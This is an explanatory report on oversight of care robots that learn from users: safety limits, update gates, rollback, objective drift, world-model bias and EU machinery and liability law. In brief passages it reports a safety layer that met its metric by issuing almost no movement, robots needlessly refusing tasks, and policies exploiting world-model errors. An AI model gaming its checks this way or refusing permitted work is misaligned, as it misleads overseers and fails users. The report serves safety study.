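When a robot's work involves touch, designers have to limit how hard it can hit or press, because a robot that helps someone into a sleeve cannot keep a minimum distance from them. Jindal and colleagues drew on two standards for industrial robots: ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers a broad range of physical hazards, and ISO/TS 15066:2016, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people.

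Slowing a robot arm greatly reduces its energy in a collision, because its kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its moving mass and v its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 0.08 joules, a twenty-fifth as much, at 0.2 metres per second.

The robot needs limits on both speed and force, and a way for a trapped person to get free. A speed limit alone would not protect someone whose hand is slowly pressed against an armrest, because the arm's motors can keep squeezing even when it has little kinetic energy. If both limits are enforced outside the learning software, a new objective can change where and how often the arm touches people, but it cannot raise the maximum speed or force.

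Force limits don't prevent harm that needs little force. A knife can cut with a gentle push, and a cup of hot liquid can scald someone without touching them if it tips. Frail skin may bruise at a pressure that a healthy adult would barely notice. A robot that has learned to help with dressing may repeat that pressure every morning, so a limit that is safe for one touch may not be safe for repeated contact.

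### Do strict limits make a care robot useless?

With a margin of 0.5 metres, the tea robot would be very safe but could never serve Ben, who needs the arm to come within 0.3 metres of him. A care worker who had to fetch every cup from where the robot stopped might reasonably return the robot.

Engineers can address this by changing the margin instead of removing the filter. If the minimum distance for Ben were 0.2 metres, the arm could move to 0.3 metres from him, where it could still approach at up to 0.1 metres per second. It would take at least 2.6 seconds to get there from 1.5 metres away. Someone would have to test that setting with Ben, and the limits on force would matter more because the arm would be closer to him. Anna's margin would stay the same.

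A limit that varies with distance also delays the robot less than a fixed one. An arm restricted to 0.2 metres per second everywhere needs 4 seconds to move from 1.5 metres to 0.7 metres. Under the barrier condition, it needs as little as 1.6 seconds and arrives at no more than the same speed. Caution can improve performance too. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, policies trained and run with a filter succeeded almost twice as often as those with no protection, because a robot that hits an obstacle doesn't finish its task.

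Tsai and colleagues want tests to distinguish between safely leaving a task unfinished and needlessly refusing it. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink because someone is blocking the doorway should get credit for putting the drink down somewhere safe. A robot that refuses to carry any hot drink would pass a test that counted only spills. Also counting needless refusals would show whether a limit was too strict.

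Another version of the objection concerns freedom. An essay on Robohub argues that a care robot has to accommodate the risks an older person chooses to take. She may sensibly prefer the chance of a fall to a life under constant monitoring. A robot that could never let its owner come to harm would have to stop her from taking a steep walk. According to the essay, robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's choice as long as only minor injury results.

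People's right to take their own risks is a good argument against robots that restrain or nag them, but limiting the speed of a robot's arm doesn't stop anyone from going for a walk. That right conflicts with safety limits when the robot itself has to create the risk, for example if a resident with shaky hands asks it for very hot tea. Refusing would treat her as a child. The robot could bring the tea in a lidded cup and set it down within her reach rather than hand it to her, so that she gets what she asked for and is less likely to spill it.

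## Testing, limiting and reversing changes to the objective

A safety filter can slow an arm that is about to come too close to someone, but it doesn't change the objective that led to the movement, so the robot may try the same movement again tomorrow. A robot that learns for months also needs a way to decide which objective updates to keep.

The September 2026 survey by Nguyen and colleagues on humanoids that change themselves after deployment separates two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing what it has learned. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it proposes a change based on its experience, and the change takes effect only if it passes a set of checks. The Berkeley arm lacks this separation because each push immediately changes the weights in use. A tea robot with two loops could give way to a push and take a wider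 path for the rest of the trip, but hold the new weight for checking overnight. Its user might have to push it again that afternoon, but that seems better than letting one push change every later trip.

### Five checks on a proposed change

Nguyen and colleagues arrange the checks in five layers. Suppose Ben has pulled the tea robot's arm closer several times, and the slow loop proposes lowering the weight on distance from 5 to 4.9.

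1. **A limit on step size.** If no single change may exceed 0.05, the robot has to refuse this one or reduce it to 4.95.
2. **A test in simulation or in a world model**, a neural network that predicts what will follow from the robot's actions. The robot tries the new weight in a model of the lounge before using it in the real one.
3. **No loss of protected safety skills.** The new version must stop for a child at least as reliably as the old one, however much better it serves Ben.
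4. **A check against user intent.** The change has to match what Ben and the people responsible for the robot want.
5. **Human power over the whole process.** People can pause learning, return to an earlier version and lock parts of the robot against change.

Working robots already limit the size of each update. For example, FAST, a method for humanoid robots, freezes a trained controller and learns only a small correction to it, with a constraint that keeps the new behaviour close to the old.

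Robo-COP, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, is the best working example of accepting and rejecting new versions. It retrains a robot's policy on the robot's own successful movements, then tries the new version on the job and keeps the old one as a fallback. In simulation, it rejected 5 of 12 new versions. Robots that never retrained succeeded in 64.8% of later tests, compared with 65.8% for robots that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every version, and 73.8% for Robo-COP. On a physical arm, Robo-COP adopted a new version for one task, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. It rejected a new version for a second task and never retrained for a third. When the researchers forced an update there, the success rate halved to 20%.

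Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces the third layer. An update could therefore improve a humanoid's overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that keeps someone safe. Robo-COP comes close, since it checks that a new version has not lost skills that earlier updates added. However, these are task skills such as grasping, and the check skips any skill the new version rarely used during its trial. Such a check could miss the loss of a behaviour like stopping for a crawling child, which a robot may need only once a year. Robo-COP also tests new versions during real work, which is reasonable for sorting objects, but in a care home the residents would be the first people exposed to a bad objective.

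For the fourth layer, Nguyen and colleagues cite research on training models from human feedback, which differs from checking a finished update against a user's wishes. They also note that a robot has no clear signal when its user has changed their mind, so one approval cannot be treated as permanent.

Software can help people control policy updates. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that prepares a record for each new policy, with its test results, known risks, required approvals and the version to return to if the new policy fails. An operator still has to confirm each release and each rollback.

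### Small changes that add up

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change. Suppose the objective that was tested and approved gives distance a weight of 5, and each update can lower that weight by at most 0.05. Forty updates can still lower it by 2.0, to 3.

| Changes so far | Weight on distance | Score of direct path | Score of wide path | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
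| 0 | 5.00 | −6.500 | −6.000 | Wide |
| 20 | 4.00 | −6.800 | −6.800 | Either |
| 21 | 3.95 | −6.815 | −6.840 | Direct |
| 40 | 3.00 | −7.100 | −7.600 | Direct |

A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would see the same small change in all forty comparisons, even though by the twenty-first change the robot's arm passes 0.3 metres from a face instead of 0.8.

The robot therefore also needs a cap on how far its objective can move from the approved one. If the weight on distance may never move more than 0.5 from its approved value, it cannot fall below 4.5, and in this room the robot keeps to the wide path. But a separate cap on each weight can still allow a dangerous combination. If the weight on distance falls to 4.5 and the penalty per second of travel rises from 1 to 1.2, both are within 0.5 of their approved values, but the direct path now scores −8.25 and the wide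 one −8.40, so the robot takes the direct path. Testers have to check how the robot behaves when several weights are at their limits together, as well as the size of each change.

Developers of language models use a similar cap. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends limiting how far a retrained model may move from a reference version, and blocking a release if a better test score coincides with a large move.

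Testing each update can also fail to stop drift. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer of diagnostic software whose updates alternately harmed two measures of accuracy: the share of sick people the software detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Each update made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. The test allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure. When it compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

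Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevented this decline. In a second simulation, where the software improved for a while and then fluctuated, comparing each update only with the first version did about as badly as approving every update, because a later version could lose all the gains and still match the first.

A robot's maker could follow the same rule by testing each proposed objective against the approved one and every version accepted since. However, Feng and colleagues found that no automatic rule could control errors forever without refusing many useful updates. They suggest a full review by experts every couple of years. A home robot's objective could change nightly, so it would probably need more frequent reviews.

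### Refusing a bad version or going back

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared refusing bad updates with reversing them. They inserted 12 deliberately damaged versions into the training of a simulated two-armed robot. In one condition, a gate tested each new version 30 times and refused it if its average score was more than 10% below that of the version in use. In another, the robot adopted every new version but reverted to an earlier one if its performance fell more than 15% below its recent level.

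The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but the researchers had made the damage so large that this was almost guaranteed. It also rejected about one in five of the versions they had not damaged, some of which may have been improvements. Rollback caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions. It missed all three from one training run, where the drops stayed within the 15% it allowed. A robot near people should use the gate first, because rollback starts only after someone has interacted with the bad version.

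This gate would also allow drift, because it compares each new version only with the current one. If ten successive versions were each 9% worse than the last, every change would be within the gate's tolerance, but the robot would end up with 39% of its original score.

Repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a harmful change. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of harmful changes and the robot proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a simulated training system, Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, reduced false acceptances from 0.005–0.021 per run to 0.001 by requiring a larger improvement. Yu's system also marks a test result as out of date once the policy behind it changes, which is a sensible rule for robots that learn. But in the one training history that Yu examined, taking the last version beat every method that chose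 by test results, by 5.6 to 10 percentage points.

Rolling a robot back to an earlier software version does not undo its physical effects. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a spilled laboratory sample, which stays lost after the robot returns to its old version. The old version may also no longer suit a robot whose gripper has worn or a room that someone has rearranged. Some of what the robot learned from the bad version can also survive the rollback. Robo-COP keeps written notes about which methods work, and a rejected policy's failures can leave advice that wrongly steers the robot away from the restored policy. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified after every change.

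Undoing the effect of a single piece of feedback is harder than restoring an earlier version of the whole objective. Suppose a teenager's joke lowers the weight on distance from 4.5 to 3.5, so the robot starts passing close to Anna. She pushes the arm away, and the weight returns to 4.5. If an engineer later finds the joke in the log and adds back the missing 1.0, the weight rises to 5.5, higher than it was before the joke. Anna's push had already reversed the joke's effect, so the engineer would have to reconsider both changes together.

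### What an auditor can read

How easily someone can review a change depends on where the robot stores it.

| Form of the change | What an auditor can read | What the auditor still has to test | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on named features | Which features count, and how much | Which paths the planner finds | Restore the saved numbers |
| Reward code | The whole scoring rule | Whether high scores match what people want | Restore the earlier file |
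| Stored text preferences | The robot's notes about its users | How the model acts on them | Edit or delete the text |
| Neural network update | Very little | The robot's behaviour as a whole | Restore the earlier network or detach the added part |

Reward code is an objective written as a short program. Nguyen and colleagues describe Eureka, a system in which a language model writes such programs and revises them after seeing how well robots learn from them. Its programs outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks. Nguyen and colleagues argue that code is much easier to audit than a change inside a neural network, because people can compare two versions line by line.

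An auditor who reads the code can also find differences between objectives that a list of weights doesn't show. The two objectives that would send the tea robot along different paths through the large lounge both have a weight of 5 on distance, but one uses "5 × distance" and the other uses "5 × the smaller of distance and 1 metre".

Text is the easiest form for a resident to read, but it is also the hardest to use to predict what the robot will do. For example, the note "Keep away from Anna's face" does not specify a distance. If the maker replaces the model that reads the note, the robot may keep a different distance even though the note has not changed. An auditor therefore needs to know the model version as well as the text.

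A neural network update can be easy to reverse even if nobody can interpret it. Many of the systems in the survey store what they learn in a small added module and leave the main network unchanged, so engineers can reverse the update by removing the module. Another design gives the network a readable setting, as in GentleHumanoid, which takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons as an input. Its operator can change how gently it touches people without retraining it. The operator can also easily check the requested limit, but only a physical test can show that the robot stays within it.

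### Measuring a robot that keeps changing

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for tracking a robot over many updates, including the adaptation rate and the transient cost. The adaptation rate is 1 divided by the number of slow-loop steps the robot needs to recover after a change in its surroundings. The transient cost is the total performance it loses before it recovers. If a new carpet cuts a robot's success rate from 90% to 60%, and its next three versions reach 75%, 85% and 90%, the adaptation rate is 1/3 and the transient cost is 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 percentage points.

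The other two measures matter more for safety:

forgetting rate = average of (best past score − current score) over all skills

safety-regression rate = slow-loop steps outside the safety limits / all slow-loop steps

Suppose a robot has ten skills and its score for stopping for a child falls from 1.00 to 0.60 while the other scores stay the same. Its forgetting rate, the average loss across skills, is 0.40 / 10 = 0.04, the same as if every skill had declined by 0.04. A maker should therefore also report the largest loss on any protected skill.

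The safety-regression rate is the share of steps at which the robot is outside its limits, so 2 of 40 steps gives a rate of 5%. The rate counts every step equally, whether it lasts an hour or a month, and ignores how serious each violation was. A robot that does nothing could also score a perfect zero. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer that removed at least 98% of violations on five tasks, but only by replacing almost every command with no movement. They didn't notice the problem in their first evaluation because they hadn't recorded task success.

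All four measures need a fixed scoring standard, such as the approved objective or an independent test of what people want. If testers scored the robot against its current objective, the robot could appear to recover from a difficulty just by giving that difficulty less weight.

No benchmark yet tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change. LIBERO measures learning over a sequence of simulated tasks but does not cover changes to the body. Nguyen and colleagues think researchers could build the missing benchmark mostly from existing parts, including simulated rooms made from phone scans and a platform with more than 100,000 test scenarios. A version for robots that learn from users would also need simulated people who change their minds, disagree and give bad feedback.

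### When one site's feedback changes every robot

Robots can become much better at their work by sharing what they learn. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their experience to retrain a shared policy. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in tests on two robots that had contributed no training data. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a policy for 16 two-armed robots using the robots' own attempts and human interventions. The policy averaged 95% success on eight tasks.

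Both studies rewarded robots for finishing tasks, so they do not show how personal preferences spread through a fleet, but the same process could spread them. If staff at one busy care home keep pushing their robots to serve faster, a shared update could bring the arm closer to residents elsewhere who never touched a robot. The maker could share skills such as gripping a cup and keep the weights on speed and distance local, though this is harder if a single neural network contains both.

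A fleet's average success rate can rise even when a minority of its robots get worse. Suppose 950 robots improve from 90% to 92% success, while 50 with an older gripper fall from 90% to 70%. The average still rises to 90.9%. *Physical AI* therefore recommends a staged release, in which a small group of supervised robots covering the full range of hardware and work gets the new version first. Robots still running the old version provide a comparison.

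The first group of robots to get a new version has to be large enough to reveal rare harm. If the new version scalds someone on average once in 1,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that no one will be scalded in the first 1,000 trips. Over 3,000 trips, that chance falls to 5%. Ten robots making 100 trips each a day could complete 3,000 trips in three days, but a three-day trial would not reveal a weight that drifts over several months.

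During such a release, robots of the same model run different versions, so an investigator has to know which one was on the robot that caused an accident.

### When the test itself is wrong

A simulated test is only as reliable as its model of the robot and the room. Nguyen and colleagues warn that wear can make a robot's model of its own body inaccurate, which undermines every check that relies on it. If the modelled arm stops within 10 centimetres but the worn arm needs 15, the robot could pass every simulated test and still hit someone.

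World models tend to predict success, which is a more worrying bias. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in *WorldFailBench*. They looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a robot's success rate. In one of the two simulators they used, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in success. Moving an armchair in a care home could create the same kind of problem.

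*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested world models on movements that were known to fail. In one set of simulated tasks, a model with ordinary training rated 80% of these failures as likely successes. For a physical arm moving a cup, 90% of the predictions for failed movements looked more like success than failure. World models are particularly weak at predicting contact, which a robot cannot avoid when it hands someone a cup. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows predicted objects falling apart or changing shape once the robot touches them.

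The best evidence for world models comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). Its world model predicted the success rates of six robot policies, and the predictions correlated almost perfectly with the real results (r = 0.983). But it predicted outcomes from the first image of each session and the actions the policy took. Ranking six policies this way is easier than predicting whether one slightly altered objective will fail in a rearranged room. World models may therefore be useful for discarding poor versions early, but passing a test in a world model should not be enough for a version to be released.

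The risk is greater if a robot is trained and tested in the same world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way may exploit the model's errors, for example by relying on physically impossible contacts. Testing in a separate simulator would help, as would trials on a real robot with dummies in place of people.

Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by altering successful movements, running them to see which failed, and training the world model on the results. The share of failures rated as successes fell from 80% to an average of 38% on the simulated tasks, and from 90% to 33% on the physical arm. In one comparison, false alarms about successful movements rose from 31% to 38%. The method depends on collecting real or simulated failures. Researchers can let a real robot drop a cup repeatedly, but they cannot let it scald residents to collect training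 data.

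## What European law requires of machines that change after sale

Product law determines whether a manufacturer has to test a changed objective or keep any record of it. In Europe, the main law for robots will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

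Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists health and safety requirements. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer has to show that it meets them, a procedure called conformity assessment, and then attach the CE mark. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for a few kinds they have to use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out the assessment.

Some of the requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The Regulation doesn't define this phrase, which refers to behaviour that develops through machine learning. A robot that revises its objective after a user pushes it clearly qualifies.

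### Hazards the manufacturer has to foresee

Every manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment. For a self-evolving machine, the assessment must include hazards that could arise later in the machine's life, if the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale as part of an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. For the tea robot, this includes hazards from raising or lowering the weight on distance, because the robot is meant to change that weight.

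It is less clear whether the duty covers lessons that users teach a robot by accident. Researchers have known for years that a robot can stop avoiding laptops because someone pushed a cup lower, but nobody intends that result. A more general rule may help, because manufacturers also have to allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a teenager praising a robot for a near miss.

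The Machinery Regulation prescribes no method for checking all the combinations of weights that a robot could reach.

### Limits on what a robot may learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the robot's safety functions in the risk assessment. A safety function, such as stopping when a person is near, is one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury. The section also bars changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This explicitly includes changes made during a learning phase.

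Read literally, the ban would forbid much of the learning described so far, because a lower weight on distance can bring the tea robot's arm closer to a face and could lead to a scald. The ban could also be read more narrowly, as protecting only the limits of safety functions, because it appears in the same clause as those limits. But the section later repeats the ban without mentioning safety functions, which supports the stricter reading. A manufacturer can satisfy both readings by fixing limits on speed, distance and force that keep people safe whatever the robot learns.

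Self-evolving control systems must meet two further conditions. They must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. If the manufacturer left the top of the staircase out of the movement space, the first condition would rule out the staircase route in the large lounge, but it would not keep the robot on the wide path past an armchair, because both paths cross the same room and serve the same task. The second condition does not specify who must be able to correct the machine or how quickly.

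Annex III also requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to tell operators in a comprehensible way what the machine is about to do and why. For example, a tea robot might announce that it will go around the chair because someone pushed its arm away yesterday. This could help people anticipate what a learning robot will do, since participants in the Berkeley study found the learning robot no easier to anticipate than the ordinary one.

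These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes it impossible to achieve their aims, the manufacturer only has to come as close to them as possible. A manufacturer could try to use this exception by arguing that nobody can yet predict everything a robot will learn from its users.

### Records of what changed

The Machinery Regulation requires three kinds of record that matter for a learning robot.

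| Record | Machines covered | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years from the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software that ensures a safety function | Self-evolving machines with some autonomy | One year from collection |
| Evidence of interventions in the installed software, or changes to it or its configuration | All | No period given |

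The five-year and one-year records serve only to show a national authority that makes a reasoned request that the machine complies with Annex III. Neither clause gives an injured person a right to see the records.

The required records are also narrow in scope. Suppose Ben's pulls lower the tea robot's weight on distance from 5 to 3 between January and March, and the robot scalds Anna in May of the following year. If a fixed safety filter performs the robot's only safety function, the one-year record covers the filter's decisions but not the weight. The five-year log may not show the change either, because nobody uploaded new safety software. If the objective counted as part of a safety system, the manufacturer would have had to record that system's decisions, but could have deleted the data from January to March before the accident.

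The third record looks more useful. It comes from section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, and covers legitimate changes as well as tampering. A learned weight could well be part of a robot's "configuration", in which case the robot would have to collect evidence of each change to it. The section leaves that classification unclear and sets no minimum time for keeping the evidence.

Section 1.1.9 also requires manufacturers to identify the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends, and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to cause danger. If a robot's compliance depended on its learned objective, these rules would arguably require protection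 against false feedback as well as hacking.

### When a notified body has to check the robot

Annex I, Part A of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that need assessment by a third party, called a notified body, as a European Parliament summary confirms. Two concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components whose self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function. The other covers machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body has to assess only that system. If a robot falls into none of the categories in Annex I, its manufacturer assesses it without a notified body.

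A robot could therefore learn a new objective every night without any outside check, as long as the learning doesn't ensure a safety function. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of their safety systems, which is also sound engineering. But it is hard to decide whether an objective that determines how close an arm comes to someone's face is outside the safety system.

The law defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The classification therefore depends on what the manufacturer relies on to protect people.

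| Robot design | What protects people | Who probably has to assess the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits keep people safe whatever the objective | The fixed limits | The manufacturer |
| Fixed limits depend on a neural network that detects people | The limits and the network | A notified body for the network, if it counts as self-evolving |
| The robot keeps its distance only because of its learned objective | The objective | A notified body |

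A manufacturer can test a design by giving the robot the worst weights it could learn and repeating the risk assessment. If the risks are still acceptable, the robot is using the objective only to choose between safe options. Otherwise, the manufacturer is relying on the objective to protect people, even if the objective is described in the manual as a comfort setting.

The answer can differ between features of the same objective. If a filter keeps the arm at a safe distance, the weight on distance may affect only Anna's comfort. But that filter would still let the robot put hot tea beside a toddler. If the robot avoids doing so only because it has learned a feature for keeping hot drinks away from children, that feature protects the child and is more than a user preference.

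The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a notified body is needed, and it can save time and money by deciding that one is not. National authorities can demand the manufacturer's documentation and, where necessary to check compliance, its source code, but they would often do so only after the robot was on the market.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar test. A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not treat optimising a product for user preferences as a safety function, provided that failure wouldn't directly put people at risk, but they count drift as a possible failure. A thermostat that learns a household's routine is normally not a safety component, because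 the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. A system that helps a car stay in its lane can be one even if the maker intended it only to improve the driver's experience, because it could steer the car into something. An objective that guides a robot arm carrying hot tea is more like the lane system, because its failure could burn someone.

This draft is useful as an analogy, but it doesn't settle the classification under the Machinery Regulation because it interprets the AI Act's definition, which is independent of the one in machinery law. A companion text, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

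Even under the AI Act's wider definition, a risky objective falls under the rules for high-risk systems only if the product also needs third-party assessment. For machinery, the European Commission ties this condition to the categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so a robot outside those categories is generally not high-risk under the AI Act.

### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

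Most machine-learning models in products stop changing once training ends, so whether these models count as "self-evolving" affects many more manufacturers than just those whose robots learn from users.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the Regulation's wording about self-evolving behaviour covers any behaviour that came from machine learning, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network that detects people can respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar scene, so it poses some of the same risks as one that is still learning. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, likewise treats this wording as the Regulation's definition of AI.

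The text also supports a narrower reading that excludes networks frozen before sale. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that is still changing, and Annex III refers to hazards that arise during a machine's life because its behaviour evolves. If lawmakers had wanted to cover every use of machine learning in a safety function, they could have left out "self-evolving".

Testing companies such as Intertek would get more paid work under the broad reading. Manufacturers that use frozen networks to detect people would avoid the cost and delay of third-party assessment under the narrow reading, unless another Annex I category applied. Workers and residents have an interest in the broad reading because an independent expert would examine more of the systems that protect them, but they might also pay more or wait longer for a robot.

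The narrow reading is closer to the meaning of "self-evolving", although the broad one addresses the risk better. The dispute matters less for a robot that revises its weights after sale, because its learning is self-evolving under both readings. But it still affects the robot's fixed safeguards, such as the network that locates people for a safety filter.

Robots that learn by other routes are harder to classify. Moxi's model, for example, may be frozen between its maker's central updates, so on the narrow reading one could argue that the company, not the robot, makes the changes. A robot that stores "prefers the cup on her left" as text changes its behaviour without changing its network, and the Machinery Regulation refers to behaviour.

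Official guidance may narrow the disagreement, though it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's machinery experts approved a chapter on corruption and parts of section 1.2.1 on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions as of October. An association of agricultural machinery makers asked for confirmation that the guide would not go beyond the law, and the Commission agreed, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

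### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act originally applied its high-risk rules directly to machinery, alongside machinery law. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery to a list of products that the AI Act affects mainly through each product's own law. The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

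Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring after sale is particularly important for a robot whose objective may drift for months before anyone gets hurt.

The AI Act contains two rules written for systems that keep learning, and the new law treats them differently.

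| AI Act rule | What it does | Must the new machinery rules reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4) | Requires designers to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data a system later learns from | Yes |
| Article 43(4) | Exempts learned changes from a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one | Not listed |

A robot that serves Ben only when he is asleep, and so learns mostly from Anna, has the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) addresses. The Commission has to carry over the part of the AI Act that contains this rule. Article 43 is outside that part and no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission's new power lets it add health and safety requirements to Annex III, which seems a poor place for Article 43's rule on when to repeat an assessment.

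Even without Article 43(4), some learned changes may not need a new assessment, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. However, that definition doesn't require the manufacturer to describe those changes in advance in the technical documentation. The more important effect of losing Article 43(4) may therefore be that manufacturers lose a clear incentive to document, before sale, how far the objective is allowed to change.

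Lawmakers justified the change by citing overlaps between the two laws and the need for simpler rules. The change would give manufacturers a single set of requirements. Industry had already raised practical concerns at the April 2025 meeting of the machinery experts, where a speaker from EUnited, an engineering industry association, asked whether manufacturers could avoid third-party certification for certain other machines if the relevant standards were late. The European Commission replied that this would not be legally possible. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, asked how the committees working on machinery, AI and cybersecurity would avoid leaving gaps between their rules.

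Trade unionists object to the move itself. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. They warn of a two-year limbo before the new rules arrive. They also fear that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could leave systems such as AI-assisted brakes outside the high-risk category.

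Moving machinery to the other list only partly explains the delay. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait anyway. The stronger objection to the move is that protections already written into the AI Act now depend on rules that the Commission has yet to adopt, and that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block. In the meantime, manufacturers can use AI Act standards to show compliance, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

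### Is a home robot a household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi would normally count as radio equipment, so whether the regulation covers a humanoid such as NEO depends largely on whether it is a "household appliance", a term the regulation doesn't define.

NEO's maker could argue that the exclusion applies because the robot is sold to households for chores, as a robot vacuum cleaner is. But a strong, general-purpose machine presents dangers that people don't associate with a vacuum cleaner or a toaster. The text doesn't mention strength or range of tasks, so it gives no clear answer. The case for excluding a care robot sold to institutions is weaker because it is not intended for domestic use. A humanoid that a company rents out to clean people's kitchens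 falls between the two because it works in homes but as part of a business.

If the exclusion applied, the robot would be exempt from the ban on dangerous learned settings and the duties to keep records. It would still need to be safe under radio equipment law, but the European Commission notes that manufacturers can assess safety under that law themselves, without having to use harmonised standards. Oddly, a robot learning from a frail woman could then face stricter rules in a care home than in her own home, where there may be no staff to notice a change.

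### Can teaching a robot modify it?

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, which can include a digital change, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. If ordinary teaching counted as a substantial modification, a care home could become the legal manufacturer of its tea-serving robot after a nurse corrected the robot by pushing it.

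This is very unlikely, because a change has to meet all of these conditions under the Machinery Regulation:

- It happens after the machine goes on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes certain extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

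The manufacturer of a learning robot plans for users to teach it, so their ordinary corrections fail the second condition. Even an unexpected lesson would usually fail the last condition. A care home would be at greater risk of becoming the robot's manufacturer if its technician removed the cap on weight changes and the robot then needed a new protective device. A non-professional user who modifies a robot for her own use does not become its manufacturer, however drastic the change.

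The more changes a manufacturer foresees, the more hazards it must include in its original risk assessment. A manufacturer that declares its robot may learn anything, so that no change counts as unplanned, therefore has more hazards to assess. Slow drift is harder to catch, because the manufacturer may say that it planned for the learning but did not intend the result. Drift is also not a substantial modification unless it makes new guards or similar measures necessary.

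### Who pays when a learned behaviour causes injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was negligent, and software counts as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

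A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, within its control. If the tea robot scalds Carla because Ben taught it to come closer, the manufacturer would therefore find it hard to rely on the robot having been safe when sold. It could still argue that the robot was not defective, for example because Carla's injury had nothing to do with what the robot learned.

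The directive normally ends liability ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period. According to its preamble, continuous learning can count as such a modification. For machinery, though, the directive uses the definition in product safety law, so planned learning would rarely restart the ten-year period.

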